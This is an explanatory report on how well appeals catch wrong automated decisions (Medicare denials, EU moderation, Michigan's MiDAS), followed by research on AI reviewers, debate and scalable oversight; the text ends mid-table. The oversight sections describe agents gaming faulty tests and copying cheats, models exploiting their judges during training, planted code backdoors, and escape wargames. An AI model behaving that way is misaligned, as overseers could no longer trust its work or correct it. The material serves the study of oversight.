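Appeals correct some wrong decisions, but they miss most when few people appeal. In a random check of US health insurance denials, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong ones within three months. In Michigan, appeals could have corrected at most a tenth of the unsound fraud findings that a computer system helped to produce. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, doesn't measure this problem because it leaves out everyone who didn't appeal.

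### The overturn rate and the error rate

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that cover more than half the people in Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before some kinds of treatment. In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

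Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those. That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials. The reversal rate does not show that about 80% of all denials are wrong, because nobody reviewed the 3.6 million that were not appealed.

Suppose every appeal reached the right answer. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *o* is the overturn rate, then the share of all denials that are wrong, *e*, must satisfy

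*ao* ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − *a*(1 − *o*).

For 2024, the share of denials that were wrong ranges from 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The true share could lie outside this range if some appeals reached the wrong answer.

How far the error rate falls below the overturn rate depends on who appeals. It will be far below if patients appeal mainly when they have a strong case, but the two could be close if appealing depends mostly on having a persistent doctor or enough free time. Appeal and overturn rates also differ between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, and overturn rates ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

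### A random check of denials

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General measured the error rate directly in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Investigators drew a random sample of the denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts checked 247 eligible denials against Medicare's coverage rules. When medical need was in dispute, doctors read the records, and a panel of three had to agree before a treatment counted as necessary.

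An estimated 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials that year, so treating the overturn rate as the error rate would have overstated wrong denials about sixfold.

When insurers denied requests that met the rules, they reversed only about a fifth of those denials within three months (2.8% of all denials). They reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone had appealed, but too few people appealed. Even a successful appeal could be slow. One cancer patient waited five extra weeks for a scan, although the panel found that the original request already contained enough evidence.

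The sample also suggests that some successful appeals overturned denials that weren't wrong. KFF's figures imply that insurers overturned at least 6% of all denials in 2019, about twice the 2.8% in the sample. The comparison is rough because the sample covered one week and left out later reversals. But a doctor can win an appeal by supplying a missing test result, even if the denial was reasonable when the insurer made it.

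A denial counts as "wrong" here if the request met Medicare's own rules. Some insurers denied scans because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first, which those rules don't require. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted these requests as meeting the rules, but couldn't tell whether the regulator would have allowed the insurers' stricter criteria.

### Why insurers reverse so many denials

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, June 2026) reports an even higher overturn rate for denied admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from illness or surgery. The 19 insurers it covers overturned 95% of the appealed denials from June 2024. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives much lower rates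 for two more expensive kinds of care.

The last two columns of the table apply the calculation above to each kind of care.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | All denials reversed on appeal | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17–99% |
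| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13–77% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice the rate for long-term care hospitals, but the shares of all denials reversed are much closer. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, and the data are compatible with most of those denials being wrong, so a low overturn rate doesn't mean the insurers were more careful.

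The inspector general reads the 95% overturn rate as a sign that some patients were denied care they needed, and worries about those who didn't appeal. Henry goes further in the American Medical Association's magazine, arguing that many patients who never appealed would probably have won (*OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*). That assumes their cases were as strong as the appealed ones, which nobody has checked. KFF adds that a high overturn rate could also mean that the first request lacked documents.

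Another explanation is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This may make insurers look harder at the first appeal, and it may also lead them to give in. As KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out, losing before the independent reviewer hurts a plan's public star rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the denial.

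Figures for 2025 fit this explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid managed care nor the marketplace plans have automatic outside review. But the markets also differ in their patients and services, so the gap can't be attributed to outside review alone.

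Outside review also can't explain the 95% by itself, because it applies to denials for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals too, and insurers upheld most of those. Money may explain part of the difference. An average stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, so insurers have more reason to defend a denial of long-term hospital care.

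The fall from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 may not be a real change. The 2025 figure covers only six insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by enrolment, so an insurer with many members but few appeals, such as Kaiser, counts for more than it would if every appeal counted equally. Insurers have to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

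### How many of these decisions were automated?

All of these figures mix decisions by people with decisions by software. The statistics that insurers must publish don't separate the two, so nobody outside the insurers can say how many of the overturned decisions were made by software. The figures are evidence about how appeals work, but only indirect evidence about how often algorithms are wrong.

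The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handled half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. At UnitedHealth the overturn rate was 99.7%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Patients have sued UnitedHealth in a class action, alleging that it used a flawed algorithm to deny care. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, report that the company calls the algorithm purely advisory and has tried to limit how much of it the plaintiffs can examine. The overturn rates show that something went wrong in the first decisions or their paperwork, but they don't show whether the algorithm was responsible.

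The 2022 review has clearer evidence about ordinary software. It also examined refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received, and found that 18% broke the rules. Most of those in the sample came from staff mistakes, such as overlooking a document, or from badly programmed systems. One system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, so the therapist appeared to be outside the insurer's network. An appeal by the therapist might have fixed a single $108 bill, but the insurer noticed the fault only when the inspector general asked for the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

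### Social media decisions in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more appeals. In the law's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These decisions also came from both people and software. The reversals are a large practical benefit, but the 30% covers only the decisions that users contested.

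The certified outside bodies have handled far fewer disputes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That count is hard to reconcile with the bodies' own reports, since one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

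Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* shows how much an overturn rate can depend on missing evidence. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. It made 7,378 default decisions without seeing the content. In the 2,907 disputes where it did see the content, it ruled against the platform 1,714 times (59%).

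The same year's work therefore supports very different rates:

| Treatment of default decisions | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| Count them as rulings against the platform | 88% |
| Leave them out | 59% |
| Assume they would have gone like reviewed disputes of the same type | about 47% |

The 88% mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the centre the content. The 47%, an estimate from the centre's rounded figures, is lower than the 59% because most default decisions concerned suspended accounts, and the centre sided with the user in only 35% of the suspensions it could review. But it reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions, and platforms may have sent the cases that were easiest to defend, so even the 47% could be far off.

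The success rate also depends on who complains. Three civil society groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed, and it ruled for them 68% of the time. Without them, the rate would be roughly 54%. These groups know the platforms' rules and choose their cases, so their success rate is weak evidence about the average post.

A second Article 21 body, User Rights in Berlin, shows a similar gap. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, and so have an interest in the system's success. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected to see the post, it decided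 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user.

Winning such a non-binding ruling often changes nothing. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%. Meta's users got the result they wanted less than 7% of the time. Meta also sent Appeals Centre Europe the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre knows of only a few cases in which platforms carried out its rulings for the three civil society groups.

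An outside reviewer can still reach different conclusions from a platform reviewing itself. HateAid won 7.2% of its internal complaints in 2025, while Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in 63% of the disputes it reviewed about content left online. The two sets of complaints differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the reviewer alone, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the platforms' 30% as a measure of their own mistakes.

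### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and set their penalties. The agency carried out a mass review of these accusations, so the errors caught on appeal can be compared with those that appeals missed.

Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Another 62,784 cases had ended in a fraud penalty that nobody appealed. When the agency reviewed these, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also involved an investigator. That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the unappealed cases.

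Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only 4,955 of the roughly 49,000 unsound findings, or about 10%. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million after the review.

The problem was already visible in the overturn rate. A state audit found that appeals confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This became known as a 92% error rate, and although it covers only appealed cases, it is close to the 85% that the agency later found among unappealed findings made by the computer alone. The rates may be similar partly because the agency often failed to notify people properly, which kept them from appealing in time. If people miss the deadline for that reason, the cases that are appealed are less likely to be only the strongest ones.

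Many of the errors arose because the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of them involved this averaging. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the next eight. Her employer would report $5,000 for the quarter, or about $385 a week over 13 weeks, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed benefits.

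A week-by-week payroll record would have disproved this without an explanation of MiDAS. But each appeal settled only one person's case, and the agency kept using the method on everyone else until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. In a further 15% of the reversals, staff only had to contact the claimant to get the missing information.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency still concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but found that they had not meant to defraud anyone. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages whenever the employer failed to supply weekly figures, so some reversals show only that fraud had not been proven. The reversals still show that the fraud penalties were unsound.

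Findings in which a person had taken part were unsound 44% of the time, compared with 85% for those made without staff involvement. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the computer may have sent investigators a different kind of case.

Political pressure led to the second half of the review. The agency began with the computer-only cases, and an early batch had a 93% error rate, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M*, an article from SBAM, a Michigan small business association. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then pressed the agency to review the rest. In January 2017, the agency announced that it was also reviewing the cases that staff had handled (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). A month later it settled a federal lawsuit over the system, in an agreement that made its new practices binding (*Unemployment Insurance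 Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). By the time the review ended in August 2017, some people had lived with a false accusation for almost four years.

### Collective challenges

When one fault affects thousands of people, they can challenge the system together instead of appealing one by one. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems, including lawsuits, protests and complaints to regulators, and traced how organisations responded.

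One common response was to settle with the people who complained without changing the system. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of nearly half the people it assessed under Medicaid. State officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit. They stopped using the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry. An organisation that grants every appeal this way would have an overturn rate of 100% but could keep making the same mistake.

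Collective challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and that institution had a cheap alternative. In 2020, the UK government withdrew an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades and used teachers' assessments instead. Three other institutions in the study faced similar conditions and also withdrew their systems within the year. Publicity alone was not enough. São Paulo's metro kept its facial recognition system despite an organised campaign, partly because it had already paid for the system.

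A court victory may also take years to have any effect. People with disabilities in Idaho challenged a formula that set their Medicaid budgets, and the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. They argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement without relying on an explanation of the formula, much as Stewart's survey of legal cases would suggest. The state still hadn't fully introduced the replacement by 2026.

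Appeals help individuals without necessarily changing the system. Sometimes the system changes before any individual gets a remedy. For example, Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, restricted minors' access to its chats while lawsuits by families were still undecided.

Pi and colleagues can't say how often collective challenges succeed. They chose well-documented cases, many of them from news reports and a database of AI incidents, so they probably missed challenges that failed with little publicity. Their study is better evidence of how such disputes unfold.

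### Measuring errors directly

The most reliable way to find out how many decisions are wrong is to have independent experts decide a random sample of cases again, including ones that weren't appealed. If about 13% of denials are wrong, a random sample of roughly 1,100 would be enough to estimate that figure to within 2 percentage points, even with 4.1 million denials in total.

Reviewers can also combine a sample of unappealed denials with the record of appeals. If they found that 10% of the unappealed denials in 2024 were wrong, and the appeals were decided correctly, the overall error rate would be about 18%. That is the 9.3% of denials reversed on appeal plus 10% of the 88.5% that were never appealed. To test whether the appeals were decided correctly, reviewers would need to re-examine some of them too, since insurers may reverse a sound denial to avoid outside review.

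The sample should include favourable decisions too, because nobody appeals an approval. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were mistaken, the wrong approvals would outnumber the denials that insurers reversed on appeal. If each record showed whether software had recommended or made the decision, reviewers could compare the software's error rate with the staff's on similar cases.

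The agency that runs Medicare examines samples of denials when it audits insurers, but it doesn't calculate an error rate from them. The inspector general has advised it to target types of care with a history of wrongful denials. That would probably uncover more errors per case reviewed, but a targeted sample can't show how common errors are overall. The inspector general also wants the agency to collect data on every request, including the type of care and the contractor involved. The agency is running a pilot in 2026 and expects to require more detailed data from all plans in 2027. Those data could help auditors decide where to look by showing where denials or reversals are unusually common, but someone would still have to reopen the cases that nobody appealed.

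## Can one AI system check another?

An AI reviewer can catch many errors in another model's work, sometimes more than experienced people find. It helps most when it is better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the overseer checks its claims. But agreement between several AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

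### Why overseers turn to AI reviewers

One reason is volume. The machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 received 19,814 papers that needed about 80,000 reviews, according to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026).

The other reason is that some outputs are too hard for a person to check alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with the language. They typically spent 50 minutes on each piece and could run the code, yet they found far fewer planted bugs than AI reviewers did. They made fewer comments than the AI reviewers, and some didn't know the software libraries the code used.

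### A critic that points to errors

An AI reviewer can serve as a critic, flagging possible errors for a person to judge. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, took in a question and an answer, quoted suspect passages and commented on each. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether a file's location began with that name. CriticGPT flagged that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. A programmer can confirm this by trying it.

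McAleese and colleagues trained the critic in four steps:

1. Programmers planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
3. A second model learned to predict their ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the second model would rate highly.

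Planting bugs gave the raters a ground truth. Without it, they might not have known whether an obscure criticism was correct or what a critique had missed.

For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases, but the critic also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Its longer critiques identified more real bugs and more false ones. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's audits of clinical models found nearly every planted flaw but also listed many trivial ones. Programmers who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

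The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no critique lowered the rating that much 6% of the time. The critic's flags seem to have picked out bad answers about four times as well as chance, though some of the difference may reflect persuasion, because only the first group read an argument against the answer.

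### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. A typical experiment works as follows:

1. Researchers give two copies of a strong model the same question and opposite answers to defend.
2. Each copy writes an argument, then replies to the other's argument over several rounds.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

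The idea is that a false answer should be harder to defend, because the opponent will look for its flaws. The judge only has to recognise the flaws that the opponent points out.

A debater's argument gives the judge evidence about the question without explaining the model's computation. Researchers assign one debater a wrong answer to defend, so its argument can't explain how it reached that answer. The judge doesn't need that explanation. If a debater quotes a line from a story showing that a character was already dead, the line is evidence regardless of why the model picked it.

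*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the stories and the judges could not, but a program confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

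| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Greater persuasiveness in debaters improved the model judges' accuracy, but in advisers it reduced it. Human judges who read a debate and were at least 75% confident in their answer were right 94% of the time.

The judges' main disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story, so debate may have helped largely by supplying quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including mathematics and logic problems. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the judge lacked the text. On the other tasks, it helped judges weaker than the debaters only slightly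 or not at all. The adviser was also easy to beat, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

When the strong model could choose which answer to defend, adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting its wrong answers, but somewhat more likely to reject its right ones.

### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that would explain such mixed results. In their version, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. A weaker judge with access to the whole problem then decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, which here gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

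| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For example, a critic of code might offer an input that makes the program fail, and the judge could work through it. Judges in these pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting many more right ones.

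In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had commented. Similarly, people in the fact-checking experiment opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation to read.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. An overseer could do this with problems whose answers she already knows. Both conditions are still a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from only five pairings.

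Results with human judges are encouraging but less certain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific developments. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser made no significant difference. But people who guessed again would also have moved from 41% towards 50%. The percentages imply 92 participants, so the final figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% and could be no better than guessing.

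When models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Judges also respond to rhetoric, not just evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tactics such as jargon and extra length moved human judges an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people. If that advantage keeps shrinking as models become more persuasive, debate will lose much of its value.

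### When the model learns from the judge

Judging is harder when developers use the judge's verdicts to train the model it is judging, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model approved its answers. Approvals kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

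The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, and it stayed near that peak instead of declining. This stability matters more than the higher peak because developers working in a field without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

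However, the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It soon won almost every time, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They think training by debate will probably produce this behaviour by default. A word limit prevents it but leaves less room for arguments that need more explanation.

### How wide a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen model pulls ahead of its overseer. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two models' ratings differ by *D* points, the stronger one should win a head-to-head comparison with probability

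1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, people comparing the two models' replies would prefer the stronger model's about 10 times out of 11.

The researchers had models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight. They fitted lines to the results and estimated how often the overseer would succeed at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
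| Debate | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a fault that a model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed.

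The estimates come from models available in early 2025 playing roles, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds in a real system. The differences between games are more informative. More capable judges did better in most of the debates, while more capable debaters gained little. Where attackers planted faults, extra capability helped them more than it helped overseers, mainly because more capable attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked.

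### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most cases lie in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *φ*, then

share missed by both = *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

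With *m* = 10%, a correlation of 0.2 means 2.8% of errors get past both reviewers, and a correlation of 0.4 means 4.6% do.

Goel and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and later measurements support them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one set of questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they would have given the same wrong answer about 13% of the time by chance, but every pair did so more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so replacing both the model and its reviewer with better ones might reduce their errors but cause the reviewer to miss a larger share of those left.

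Adding more reviewers helps less and less. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is *ρ*, their votes contain about as much information as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. The formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth fewer than three.

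A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong. In the first of these studies, all nine judges gave the wrong answer to the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never all get the same item wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 of its judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third. Some of these items may have been hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models share a particular defect.

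Choosing a reviewer from another company helps only somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built for judging made many of the same errors as general-purpose ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

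Discussion can also lead panels to abandon a right answer. When Carro and colleagues let three copies of one model discuss a debate, a copy that was alone in its answer abandoned it 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but it didn't help panels of seven copies of the same model.

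*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of AI systems that looked for planted errors in astrophysics papers. It describes the reviewers as catching visibly different sets of errors, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.54. Pairs of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had similar correlations, from 0.16 to 0.60, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis. Even at a correlation of 0.54, two reviewers who each missed 10% of errors would both miss only about 6%. A second AI reviewer is therefore worth having for its extra flags, though it also raises extra false alarms and its approval is a poor reason to dismiss a complaint.

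### Arguments that hide their flaw

Even a judge who makes no mistakes could lose track of a long argument, so researchers have proposed debates that break an argument into smaller claims. The opponent picks the claim it thinks is false, and the debaters keep breaking that claim down until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

This fails if the opponent can't find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true. The opponent may be sure that one is false, because fast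 tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. But finding the false claim could take too long on any computer. If the opponent picks a range at random, it will almost always pick a true claim and lose.

A judge could settle this dispute by running the fast test. Most questions have no such quick test, and the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw in its own argument is either.

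In the reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 99.9% and still be certain that one of them is false. To show that a particular estimate is badly wrong, the prover would have to know which range contains the divisor. If neither side can tell which claim is false, hiding the flaw gains the prover very little. This is a theorem about idealised debaters, whereas the experiments above used simpler debates in which the judge read the whole exchange.

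### When a caught error still spreads

An AI reviewer can reject a bad output and still fail to stop other systems from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code couldn't pass. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

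When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's code, 94% of agents cheated after a teammate's cheat had passed the automatic check, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

That check only ran the tests, so Vaid replaced it with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the team's records, nearly always labelled as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model can recognise a violation almost every time and still commit it. One likely reason is that the rejected code showed the agents a method that worked, while every honest solution failed the faulty test.

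Catching cheats quickly matters because later corrections only partly undid the effect of accepting them. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted or rejected it, compared with 82% if it had been accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six others. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating didn't always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem.

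These rates may not apply to other models or tasks. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all involved code with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

An overseer who reverses one agent's output should therefore also check the work of any agent that saw it. Deleting rejected work from the shared records might stop the copying, but Vaid didn't test this.

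## Could a wrong output pass every outside check?

In principle, a wrong output could pass every outside check people can design if the model had learned to give answers people would believe, even when its own computation contained better information. This argument doesn't establish how likely that is. Access to the model's internals is the natural remedy, but in recent experiments it has only occasionally given auditors an advantage over outside testing.

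### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

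Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake while the predicted video still looks perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the model uses it but the output doesn't reveal it.

Developers could add a second part to the model, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They could train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers the hard ones correctly. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from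 the video.

| What happens | A person's conclusion | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | In the room | In the room | In the room |
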